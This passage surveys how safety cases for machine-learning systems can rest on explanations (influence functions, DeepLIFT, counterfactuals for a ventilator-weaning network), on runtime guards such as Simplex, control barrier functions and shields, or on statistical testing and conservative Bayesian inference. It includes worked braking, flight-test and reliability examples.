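In the later paper, Jia and colleagues use three explanation methods to support three claims. The first supports the decision to exclude patients whose extubation failed from the training data. They trained one network without those patients and another with them, and overall accuracy changed only slightly. They picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The first network correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, while the second predicted the patient was ready to come off.

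To find out which training examples had contributed to the error, they used influence functions. Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, L, a measure of error. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test case would change if one training example, z, had slightly more weight:

I(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves. A positive result means z made the prediction worse.

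For example, suppose a very simple model predicts the same number, θ, for everyone, with loss ½(value − θ)². If the training values are 2, 4 and 9, the best θ is their average, 5, and H is 1. For a test value of 3, the influence of the 9 is −(5 − 3)(5 − 9) = 8, so it was harmful. The influence of the 2 is −(5 − 3)(5 − 2) = −6, so it helped. Removing the 9 and retraining would bring the prediction down to 3, the test value. For a large network, the formula avoids retraining once for every example.

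Three of the 15 most harmful training examples for the ventilator patient came from failed extubations. Of the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues take this as support for excluding failed extubations, and in the safety argument they use the result to support the claim that the choice of trained model respects the safety requirement.

One patient is weak evidence for that claim, particularly one chosen because the networks disagreed. Counting how often each network wrongly predicts that a patient is ready would be a more direct test, and it requires no explanation of the predictions. Influence functions are more useful when nobody knows which part of the data is causing errors. Engineers can then start from a wrong prediction and look for what the training examples that contributed most to it have in common.

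### Ranking the features

The second method, DeepLIFT, supports the claim that the network has learned a valid clinical association. It compares the network's internal activity for a given patient with that for a reference input, and divides the difference in output among the features. The reference here is an imaginary patient with every feature at its lowest value in the data.

Averaged over the whole dataset, the five most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the concentration of oxygen supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with a published weaning checklist, consulted clinicians, and found that the ranking matched clinical expectations.

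An important feature can still score low. With this reference, a feature at its lowest value automatically scores zero, as Jia, Kaul and colleagues point out for one patient's rate of spontaneous breathing. Averaging can also hide a feature that pushes the prediction up for some patients and down for others. The ranking shows that the network responds to sensible factors, but it is weaker evidence that the other features have no effect on its predictions.

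McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, better demonstrate what a ranking can add. They compared the convolutional network with another deep network trained on the same data. Their accuracies were 86.5% and 87.1%, and both had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94. The simpler network in the table above had an AUC of only 0.76 with 85% accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that comparison. DeepLIFT gave quite different rankings for the two deep networks. The second gave more weight to age and gender, and less to several clinical factors such as the depth of breaths.

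The rankings give a regulator a reason to prefer one network over the other, which the scores alone do not. However, McDermid and colleagues did not test whether the second network did worse for any group of patients or in another hospital. They also warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because a model that ignores a protected characteristic can still be unfair. With only 25 named features, an assessor could also detect dependence on gender without looking inside the networks, by changing the recorded gender and running them again.

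### Measuring the distance to a different prediction

The third method supports the claim that the network is robust. Jia and colleagues use a program called DiCE to search for counterfactuals, and reason that a model is harder to fool if it takes a large change in its inputs to change its prediction. They suggest measuring the input change as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one feature moves by 0.3 on a common scale and another by 0.4, the distance is 0.5. Distances for many patients could yield a robustness score for the whole model.

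Jia and colleagues report counterfactuals for one patient, a 78-year-old woman. The network's output for her was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. DiCE found three altered versions of her record, with five, nine and five features changed, that lowered the output to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. All three included a successful trial of breathing without full support, a different ventilator mode and a lower airway pressure. Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features have to change to bring the output below the threshold, which they count as robustness for this patient. They acknowledge that one patient cannot establish the model's robustness in general.

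Even for this patient, the search does not show that five changes is the minimum. Jia, Kaul and colleagues had already found that one change in the nine-change version was unnecessary, because restoring the oxygen pressure in the blood moved the output only from 0.168 to 0.169. A counterfactual shows that a certain change is enough to alter the prediction, but a claim of robustness requires that no smaller change would be enough, and only an exhaustive search or a proof can establish that.

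Counterfactuals might also help clinicians plan treatment, by showing what would have to be different for the network to predict that a patient was ready to breathe alone. But it would be dangerous to read them as advice, because lowering the airway pressure might change the prediction without making the patient any readier. Jia and colleagues say that the network does not recommend a course of action and that clinicians must form their own plan. Nobody had yet used the network in practice, so the study has no evidence on whether the explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

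### The right explanation for the right person

A feature ranking may suit a regulator and be useless to a driver. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*, offer a reusable argument for showing that a system is interpretable enough for a particular purpose. Engineers first state why the system needs to be interpretable. They then support three claims:

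- The method is right. It explains what the reader needs to know, and is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the place where they work.
- The format is right, so that those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently to refer the patient. Clinicians work in a similar order, so they can compare the map with the scan and then judge whether the diagnosis fits the map. They receive this explanation in the clinic with each diagnosis.

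Neither network is interpretable, and no post-hoc method explains either one. Clinicians can see the intermediate map, but not how the first network produced it or how the second processed it. Ward and Habli still count the system as transparent at the level of its overall logic. That kind of transparency is a much weaker requirement than explaining a model, and engineers can meet it by dividing a task into steps whose results people can check.

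Engineers decide for themselves whether they need an explanation, and the pattern then helps them judge it. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance for the York programme, describes interpretability as "one way" to provide assurance. One project may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while a project that cannot tolerate any accident may need to predict the model's behaviour in advance.

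McDermid and colleagues go further in matching methods to readers. These are some of their suggestions, which they call illustrative:

| Reader | Purpose | Timing | Possible methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Confidence and compliance | Before deployment | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential instances |
| Accident investigator | Understanding the event and improving the system | After an incident | Counterfactuals, SHAP, shuffling a feature to see how far performance drops |
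| Clinician | Deciding whether to accept a prediction | With the prediction | Interpretable models, counterfactuals |
| Patient | Challenging a prediction | With the prediction | Interpretable models, SHAP, DeepLIFT |

Some explanation methods are too slow for some systems. The DeepLIFT rankings for the ventilator networks took one to two minutes on a modest computer, which is acceptable for a prediction about the next hour but useless for emergency braking. McDermid and colleagues also doubt that drivers would benefit from explanations at the moment of decision. They think a more powerful opaque model may be justifiable in a car if investigators can explain its behaviour after an incident.

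*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, takes a similar view of operators. It distinguishes between systems by what the human has to do. Someone who takes over from an automated system needs to know what is happening, why the system is handing over and what they can do about it. They don't need to understand the model's internal logic, and doing so could even be harmful if it slowed them down. The paper considers an explanation essential for a doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis, because the doctor has to decide whether to accept it. A fully autonomous system has no operator to inform. It needs strong guarantees about its behaviour before deployment, and explanations may help investigators after a failure.

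### Whether the explanation is correct

Delseny and colleagues also warn that an explanation can give a certification authority confidence only if it is correct, and that methods for producing evidence of its correctness were still lacking in 2021. They leave open how much certification needs explainability.

The ventilator argument has this weakness. It claims separately that DeepLIFT and DiCE were reasonable choices, and supports each claim with the researchers' reasons for choosing the method. One reason is that DeepLIFT can score a feature even where the ordinary gradient would be zero. These are good reasons to try a method, but they do not show how faithful its results are to this network.

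A year after Delseny and colleagues' warning, Jia and colleagues reported that researchers still had no agreed measures for comparing explanation methods. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) reports that the frameworks that apply to AI in Britain's National Health Service do not yet offer a consistent way to build transparency into a safety case or hazard log.

### Which claims would fail without an explanation

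The ventilator argument makes it possible to test whether explanation is really optional.

| Claim | Explanation used | Evidence that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Influential patients | A count of how often each network wrongly predicts readiness, including for patients whose extubation failed |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Tests on many altered inputs, or a proof that small changes cannot alter the prediction |
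| The network has learned a valid clinical association | Feature ranking | A clinical study comparing predictions with what happens to patients |
| The network performs well | None | Already supported by test scores |

In the argument as Jia and colleagues have drawn it, every branch has to hold. Without the feature ranking, the claim about clinical association would have no support, so the claim that the network meets its safety requirement would also fail. In that sense, their safety case does require an explanation.

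It does so because of how they chose to support the claim. They define clinical association as a link between the system's output and the patient's condition, which a clinical study could establish without examining the features. They expect that clinical trials will often be necessary anyway. The ranking is most useful before a trial, when clinicians have to judge, without any outcomes, whether a network is sound enough to try on patients.

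The York group's general method, AMLAS, does not require an explanation either. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) summarises it in six phases: defining the model's role, setting its requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. None includes a step for explaining the model, though requirements for explainability can come from a separate process that considers whether a system is socially and ethically acceptable. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for their SMIRK safety case, which contains no explanations of the networks.

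A test score can establish more for SMIRK than for the ventilator network. SMIRK's simulator supplies correct labels, so a missed detection is plainly an error. The ventilator network's labels come from hospital records of when clinicians removed the breathing tube, which may not have been the best time. A network could therefore score well while repeating the clinicians' mistakes. Clinicians who review a feature ranking can apply medical knowledge that the labels don't contain, so an explanation adds more to the ventilator network's safety case than it would to SMIRK's.

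A safety case depends more directly on explanation when it claims that a human expert will catch the model's errors. A doctor who is expected to reject bad predictions needs some basis for telling them from good ones. The retinal system shows that this basis can be an intermediate result the doctor can check, rather than an account of how the model works.

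## The case for guarding the model instead of explaining it

A doctor who can reject a model's bad diagnosis is a safeguard outside the model. Engineers can build a similar safeguard into a machine by adding a guard, a separate component that checks the model's proposed actions while the system runs and overrides unsafe ones. If they can show that the guard works, the model can be wrong without causing harm, and they do not have to explain its errors in the safety case.

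### Putting less trust in the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby start from a premise that Sivakumar and colleagues would accept. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold that both the people who build a critical system and those who assess it need the near-complete understanding that engineers have traditionally relied on. Their 2025 paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, adds that people need to know how a system fails and why it has its critical properties.

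Bloomfield and Rushby differ from Sivakumar and colleagues over what to do when a component is a large neural network. They judge that nobody can understand such a component well enough, so they want to design the system to depend on it as little as possible, which they call the dependability perspective. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek assurance of the learned component itself by analysing it, testing it or restricting its use. They see a continuum between the two and some merit in both, but by October 2025 they were telling engineers to treat learned components as "untrusted black boxes" and to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

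Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, hold much the same view. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, they write that systems with learned components typically need a design that takes responsibility for safety away from those components. They think heatmaps (saliency maps) could make a black box "somewhat greyish", but they would still rest the safety argument on a simple last layer of defence.

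People still have to understand the hazards, the guard and the assumptions behind it under this approach. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, generalises a principle from British nuclear regulation: those who decide to deploy a system should understand the relevant risks well enough to accept responsibility for them. He proposes that they write down why their understanding is enough for the decision. He also warns that people often believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A fluent explanation of a neural network or a tidy diagram of a guard could easily encourage that mistake.

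A guard also makes the required reliability easier to reach. Suppose a model proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop one such action in 10,000. The system then causes harm once in ten million hours, roughly the rate that Bloomfield and Rushby calculated for cars that cause one death per billion miles. Nobody has to show that the network itself is that reliable. However, the guard has to achieve its one-in-10,000 failure rate in the situations where the model fails, and it may be most likely to fail in those same situations.

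### How a guard takes over

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented in 1998. Engineers wanted to use high-performance controllers that could not provide the required guarantees, as *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) explains, so they paired each one with a simpler controller that could. In a later version, the Neural Simplex Architecture, the high-performance controller is a neural network. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

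1. The model proposes an action, such as an acceleration or a steering angle.
2. A trusted monitor works out whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe if the action went ahead until the next check.
3. If it could, a switch passes the action on. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup controller.
4. The backup controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, carries out a safe manoeuvre such as braking to a stop.
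5. The switch returns control to the model once the system is safe again by some margin. Without a margin, control could flip back and forth at every check.

Checking an action is often much easier than choosing one, because the monitor does not assess whether the action is good or what the model based it on. A planner may have to search thousands of possible paths, while the monitor only tests whether the chosen path hits anything.

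In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a practice that uses this idea to limit the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft that contain complex functions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a template for the corresponding part of an assurance case. It combines three guards with a set of recovery actions. The environmental guard checks whether the system is in suitable surroundings, the health guard checks whether its parts are working, and the behaviour guard checks whether its actions are safe.

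The backup controller needs a safe manoeuvre. A car can usually brake to a stop, and an aircraft can turn away and hold its altitude. A ventilator is harder to guard this way because stopping it could kill the patient.

### A braking guard

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s every second. The distance it needs is:

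vτ + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

Here v is the speed, τ the delay and a the braking deceleration. The guard has to act slightly before the car is 26.25 m from the obstacle, because the car keeps moving between checks. If the guard checks every 0.1 seconds and the model proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will have covered about 1.5 m and reached 15.2 m/s by the next check, and will then need almost 26.9 m to stop. The guard must therefore reject the acceleration if the obstacle is less than about 28.4 m away.

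A guard of this kind does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard. A control barrier function allows it to intervene gradually. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions for the Safe Navigation* (2025) gives the usual definition. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if, in every state in and just around the safe region, at least one available action u satisfies the inequality:

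dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The inequality therefore limits how fast the safety margin can shrink, and at the edge of the safe region the margin cannot shrink at all. A safety filter passes the model's action through if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does.

For the car, let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop, and let α(h) be h per second, so that a margin of 10 m may shrink at no more than 10 m/s. With acceleration u, the margin changes at −v − (τ + v/a)u. At 15 m/s, the inequality becomes u ≤ (h − 15)/3.

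| Distance to obstacle | Margin, h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 56.25 m | 30 m | 5 m/s² |
| 41.25 m | 15 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 36.25 m | 10 m | −1.7 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 26.25 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (hard braking) |

This simplified version assumes the brakes respond immediately and treats the half-second delay only as extra margin. A real design would have to model the delay.

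Shielding does a similar job for models that choose from a fixed list of actions. The shield removes the unsafe actions from the list, and the model chooses among the rest. Shielding is common in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to earlier work on software that responds continuously to its environment. The first shields for reinforcement learning ruled out all harm, provided the description of the environment was correct, while later ones allow actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold.

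None of these guards uses the model's weights, but each needs a specification of what counts as harm, a way to predict how the system will move, and accurate information about its current situation.

### When the pedestrian is missing from the scene

The braking guard takes the distance to the obstacle as given. In a self-driving car, that distance comes from perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Suppose a pedestrian stands 30 m ahead and a van is parked 80 m ahead, but the perception network misses the pedestrian.

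| | Nearest obstacle | Distance needed to stop | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scene | 30 m | 26.25 m | It should start braking within 4 m |
| Perceived scene | 80 m | 26.25 m | It allows the car to drive another 53.75 m |

The car reaches the pedestrian two seconds later at full speed. The guard would first brake about 24 m beyond that point, to avoid the van. Its calculation is correct, and a proof that the car always stops before the nearest reported obstacle would still be valid. Even if the pedestrian appeared in the perceived scene at a distance of 15 m, the car would travel half that distance before the brakes responded and would hit the pedestrian at about 11.6 m/s.

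The same error misleads both the model and the guard, so when the model fails in this way, the guard almost always fails too. Multiplying their failure rates, as in the earlier example, would badly underestimate how often both fail.

For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between "assuredly guarded" and "unassuredly guarded" systems. A geofence, which keeps a drone from crossing a virtual boundary, is an example of an assured guard. It compares the drone's position and velocity with a stored map and uses no machine learning. A guard for a self-driving car usually has to know where the other road users are, which is hard to determine without machine learning. Engineers can assure such a guard's reasoning by conventional methods, but not the accuracy of its information about those road users.

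The two running examples differ in this respect. ACAS Xu works with distances, bearings and speeds that other equipment supplies, whereas the pedestrian detector must first find the pedestrian. Engineers can even use the original ACAS Xu lookup table to correct a network that imitates it.

### Guards in flight and in simulation

The strongest recent test of a guard on a real vehicle used a guard that needed no learned perception. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe fitting it to the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet, and flying it in September 2024. They believe it was the first control strategy based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot stood in for the untrusted model and deliberately tried to break the limits the guard enforced.

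The guard repeatedly simulates its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The smallest safety margin along the simulated path becomes h. The guard then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the guard starts to intervene. When βh is 3, the backup command has a weight of 5%. When βh is 0.7, the two commands have about equal weight, and at the edge of the safe region the pilot's command has none. As the aircraft moves away from the edge, λ falls and the pilot gradually regains control.

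The guard completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, it kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly past both limits. In another, the pilot spent ten minutes trying to breach a geofence, an altitude floor and a g-force limit, sometimes rolling the aircraft towards the fence while the guard rolled it away. The aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor.

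The g-force did exceed its limit of 4 g by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had limited only the commanded g-force, and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than their model of the aircraft predicted. That model also represents the jet as a single point and leaves out wind. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies to the simplified aircraft, and the flights are evidence that the model was close enough to the real aircraft in these conditions. There were too few flights to establish a failure rate, and a neural network might issue stranger commands than any test pilot.

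In simulation, *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) used a safety filter to guard a learned driving policy that its developers had deliberately left undertrained. In four traffic scenarios, the policy alone hit the edge of the road 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times on average over five runs. With the filter, it never did. This shows that a guard can prevent a specified kind of harm even if the model is poor and nobody understands it, although the filter in this test had an accurate description of the road edges.

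A guard also enforces only what engineers have specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing driving guards mainly check for collisions, road limits and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. They do not check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission, for example by passing the remaining checkpoints within its budget and without entering a restricted area, so a series of individually safe actions could leave the vehicle with no acceptable way to continue.

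### Making the guard less dependent on perception

Some guards allow for errors in the network's output. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes such a guard, called a shield, for an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a taxiway. The method replaces the network's single estimate of the aircraft's position with a set of possible positions, which contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. At ten images a second, a set that is right 99% of the time will still be wrong about 360 times an hour. The probability also depends on the images in operation resembling those that engineers used to calibrate the sets.

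*GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which an attacker slightly alters the observations to steer a simulated taxiing aircraft out of its safe limits. Both methods suit networks that estimate a specific quantity with some error, such as the distance from a centreline. It is harder to allow for a pedestrian the network misses, because there is no estimate to put an error margin around.

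Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want perception components to report when they are uncertain or something is unknown, so that a guard does not treat a doubtful detection as fact. These reports would help when the network could not identify a shape, but not when it confidently treated a pedestrian as part of the background.

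#### Separate sensors and narrower conditions

The guard can instead use its own sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something like automatic emergency braking, which can use radar and conventional control rules. They think strong assurance is feasible if the guard covers only a very narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. They call this a micro-ODD, a small piece of the operational design domain. Such a guard can brake without first classifying an object as a pedestrian.

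SMIRK uses a network to classify objects so that the car does not brake for cones and cubes, but if the network misses a pedestrian, the emergency brake does not engage. A guard that ignored the network would not fail in this way, but it would also brake for harmless objects.

Covering city streets as well as highways would take several narrow guards. Running them all at once might cause too many false alarms, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose a selector that activates the right one. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognise the conditions. They argue that this is a much simpler task than recognising everything on the road, and that the trustworthiness perspective may provide adequate assurance for it. This is plausible, but a selector that mistakes a city street for a highway could leave the city-street guard inactive.

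#### Diverse models

Where a guard needs learned perception, engineers can give it a different network from the main system's. The benefit depends on how often both networks fail together. As an invented example, if each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million if their failures were independent, but one time in 1,000 if they always failed together.

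| How the misses are distributed | How often both networks miss |
|---|---|
| The misses are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both find the same 1% of situations difficult, and each misses 10% of pedestrians there | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each finds a different 1% of situations difficult, and neither misses anyone elsewhere | Never |

In the second row, the networks still fail independently within the difficult situations. They fail together 100 times more often than the simple multiplication suggests, only because the same situations are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller developed a general model of this effect in 1989, for different versions of a program that perform the same task:

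P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the situations that are difficult for A are also difficult for B. It is zero if difficulty for A is unrelated to difficulty for B, and negative if each does well where the other does badly.

There are good reasons to expect a positive covariance between two pedestrian detectors. Darkness and partial concealment make the task harder for any camera, and developers may train both networks on similar images with the same gaps. A radar and a camera are more likely to fail in different situations, although a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is initially hidden from both. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components generally make a system more reliable, but they consider it difficult to show that diversity helps in a particular system and to estimate by how much. Joint failures are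 also much rarer than single ones, so measuring them takes far more data.

#### Layers of protection

Nuclear plants have successive layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that a failure in one layer does not by itself cause an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt this idea to systems with learned components. They propose adding a safety system between the main driving system and the emergency brake. The safety system would use its own, simpler learned model of the surroundings.

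In their example, the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and is prepared to drive over it. The emergency system would detect only an unidentified obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. The safety system could treat the object as possibly hazardous while it was still some way off, and change lanes.

The argument for safety in this design rests on the emergency brake, so the safety system does not have to be highly reliable. It only has to reduce how often the car needs the brake, and engineers can support that claim with weaker evidence. The design is therefore fairly convincing for forward collisions that a simple radar brake can handle. It is less convincing where the last layer also needs learned perception, because the argument then depends on how often the layers fail together, which is unknown.

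In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby would like to assure the perceived scene itself. They suggest building perception around a model of the world that predicts what the sensors should detect next. A large difference between prediction and data would indicate a problem and trigger a slower, more careful analysis. The system would not lose track of a pedestrian it had already detected just because a network missed them in one image. However, a pedestrian it had never detected would trigger the analysis only by causing a large enough prediction error, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no measurements of how often that would happen.

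### What false alarms cost

A braking guard that never let the car move would protect every pedestrian but be useless, so a guard must also avoid unnecessary interventions. Bloomfield and Rushby regard such interventions as a serious objection to simple guards. The guard may brake outside the conditions it was designed for, or when the main system was already planning to steer around the obstacle. It may also brake hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the safety case has to treat the guard as a hazard too.

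Even a very low error rate per check can be too high. A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million produced a false alarm, the car would brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving.

Adding a second guard does not remove the problem. If either guard can apply the brakes, false alarms from both make the car brake needlessly about every 14 hours. If both must agree, false alarms become much rarer, but a miss by either one prevents braking. If each guard independently misses one case in 1,000, together they miss almost two in 1,000. SMIRK's anomaly detector similarly reduced needless braking but greatly increased the number of missed pedestrians.

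Caution also has drawbacks in flight, though milder ones. Singletary and colleagues report that their guard activated farther from the altitude floor than necessary, and that the jet bobbed slightly while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. A stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing but taken more control from the pilot.

### Explaining the guard

People who have to trust or investigate a guard may want to know why it intervened, and the reason can be hard to see even when the guard contains no neural network. A shield, for example, is typically a large table listing the permitted actions for every possible state. Rieder and colleagues explain the shield with small decision trees and leave the learned model unexplained.

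Their method starts from a description of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. For every state and action, a program calculates the risk of harm if the system takes that action and then the safest available one at every later step. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. A state is safe if all its actions fall below the threshold, critical if only some do, dangerous if none do, and unsafe if harm has already occurred.

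Rieder and colleagues illustrate the three levels of explanation with a vehicle at position 3 and an object at position 7. A tree computed in advance classifies the situation as critical because the object is between 3 and 10 m away. A second tree shows that only braking is permitted when the object is less than 5 m away. If the user asks what is wrong with keeping the same speed, the program explains that the vehicle would be at position 5 after the next step, and that even braking from there would end in a collision.

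They tested the method on three kinds of simulated task, including driving on a highway and taxiing an aircraft. Tree size is the number of nodes, counting both decision points and end points.

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | Top-level tree | Second-level tree, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two-lane highway, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
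| Three-lane highway, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft (first version) | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The top-level tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does, so Rudin's objection that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere does not apply to it. Exact trees can be small here because the shield enforces a fairly simple rule and users can supply helpful quantities such as the distance to the nearest vehicle.

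Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study for future work, so they did not test whether people understand the trees. A tree with 57 nodes is far easier to read than a table with 232,216 entries, but an operator would struggle to use it in an emergency. It is better suited to an assessor or an investigator, who has time to study it.

These explanations also depend on perception, as the guard does. If the pedestrian is missing from the perceived scene, a decision tree will classify the situation as safe because the nearest recorded obstacle is 80 m away. An investigator could compare that record with the actual scene and establish that perception failed and the guard did not, but would need another method to find out why the network missed the pedestrian.

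## Whether testing and operating experience can be enough

If a guard relies on learned perception, its value depends on how often it fails at the same time as the model, which engineers usually don't know. They could try to measure this by running the whole system and counting how often it causes harm. They wouldn't need to explain the model to do so, but what they can establish from the count depends on how rare the failures have to be.

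### How long a system must run without failing

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with confidence c that the rate is below λ, engineers must run the system for long enough that a rate of λ would produce a clean record with a probability of only 1 − c:

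e^(−λt) = 1 − c, so t = −ln(1 − c)/λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the system has to run for 3/λ hours.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One system running nonstop | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

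Testing alone is practical for the first rate and, with a large fleet, for the second. It is infeasible for the third, which is the rate required for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli.

The formula also works when counting predictions instead of hours. The ventilator network's test set had 231 patients, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the network's error rate was below about 1.3%.

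*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence of this kind means that a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, engineers need a prior, a starting belief about the failure rate that they update with the test results. If engineers know nothing else about a system, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that after n hours without a failure, the chance of another n without one is about 50%.

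One failure during the test raises the required time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, a manageable increase. The bigger problem is that engineers will want to fix the fault, and they will then have a different system to test.

### What prior confidence adds

Airliners do get certified, because engineers have examined the software and have good reason to think it contains few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines that belief with the test results. The belief is usually incomplete. An engineer may be 95% confident that there are no faults, but not know how often the system would fail if there were some. CBI considers every prior that fits the belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

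Let θ be the prior confidence that the system has no faults, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would survive n hours of testing. After n failure-free hours, the chance that the next 10n hours will also be free of failures is:

[θ + (1 − θ)x¹¹] / [θ + (1 − θ)x]

CBI takes the value of x that makes this chance smallest.

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Lowest chance that the next 10n hours are failure-free |
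|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 0% | No guarantee |

Bloomfield and Rushby consider an engineer who is 95% confident before testing that a system has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failure, the engineer can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. Almost all of this expectation rests on the prior confidence, which already implies at least a 95% chance that the system will never fail. The test adds only about one percentage point. If the prior confidence is too high, a short test will not reveal it.

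Engineers can also build the safety case in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A fleet may operate for a billion hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for that year, and ten systems running continuously could complete them in about six weeks. Experience from the first year then supports operation in the second, and so on. If the fleet's annual hours grew tenfold each year, they would reach a billion in the fifth year.

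Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that bootstrapping needs a justified prior and that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones. They consider this difference in risk ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage.

#### Where the prior would come from

Reviewers of conventional software base their prior on reading the specification and the code, which they cannot do with an opaque model. In any case, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that nobody can expect driverless-car software to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. SMIRK's developers, for example, know that its detector misses some pedestrians. For such a model, θ is zero and the tenfold multiplier no longer applies.

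Versions of CBI for driverless cars therefore start from a weaker belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), fairly high prior confidence could reduce the test miles needed to a feasible number.

How much a prior belief helps depends on how strong it is. Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, p. If they are already 90% confident that it is at most a tenth of p, they need about 0.8/p failure-free hours under the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief, compared with 3/p without the belief. If they are only 50% confident, they need 3.3/p, so the belief doesn't reduce the testing required.

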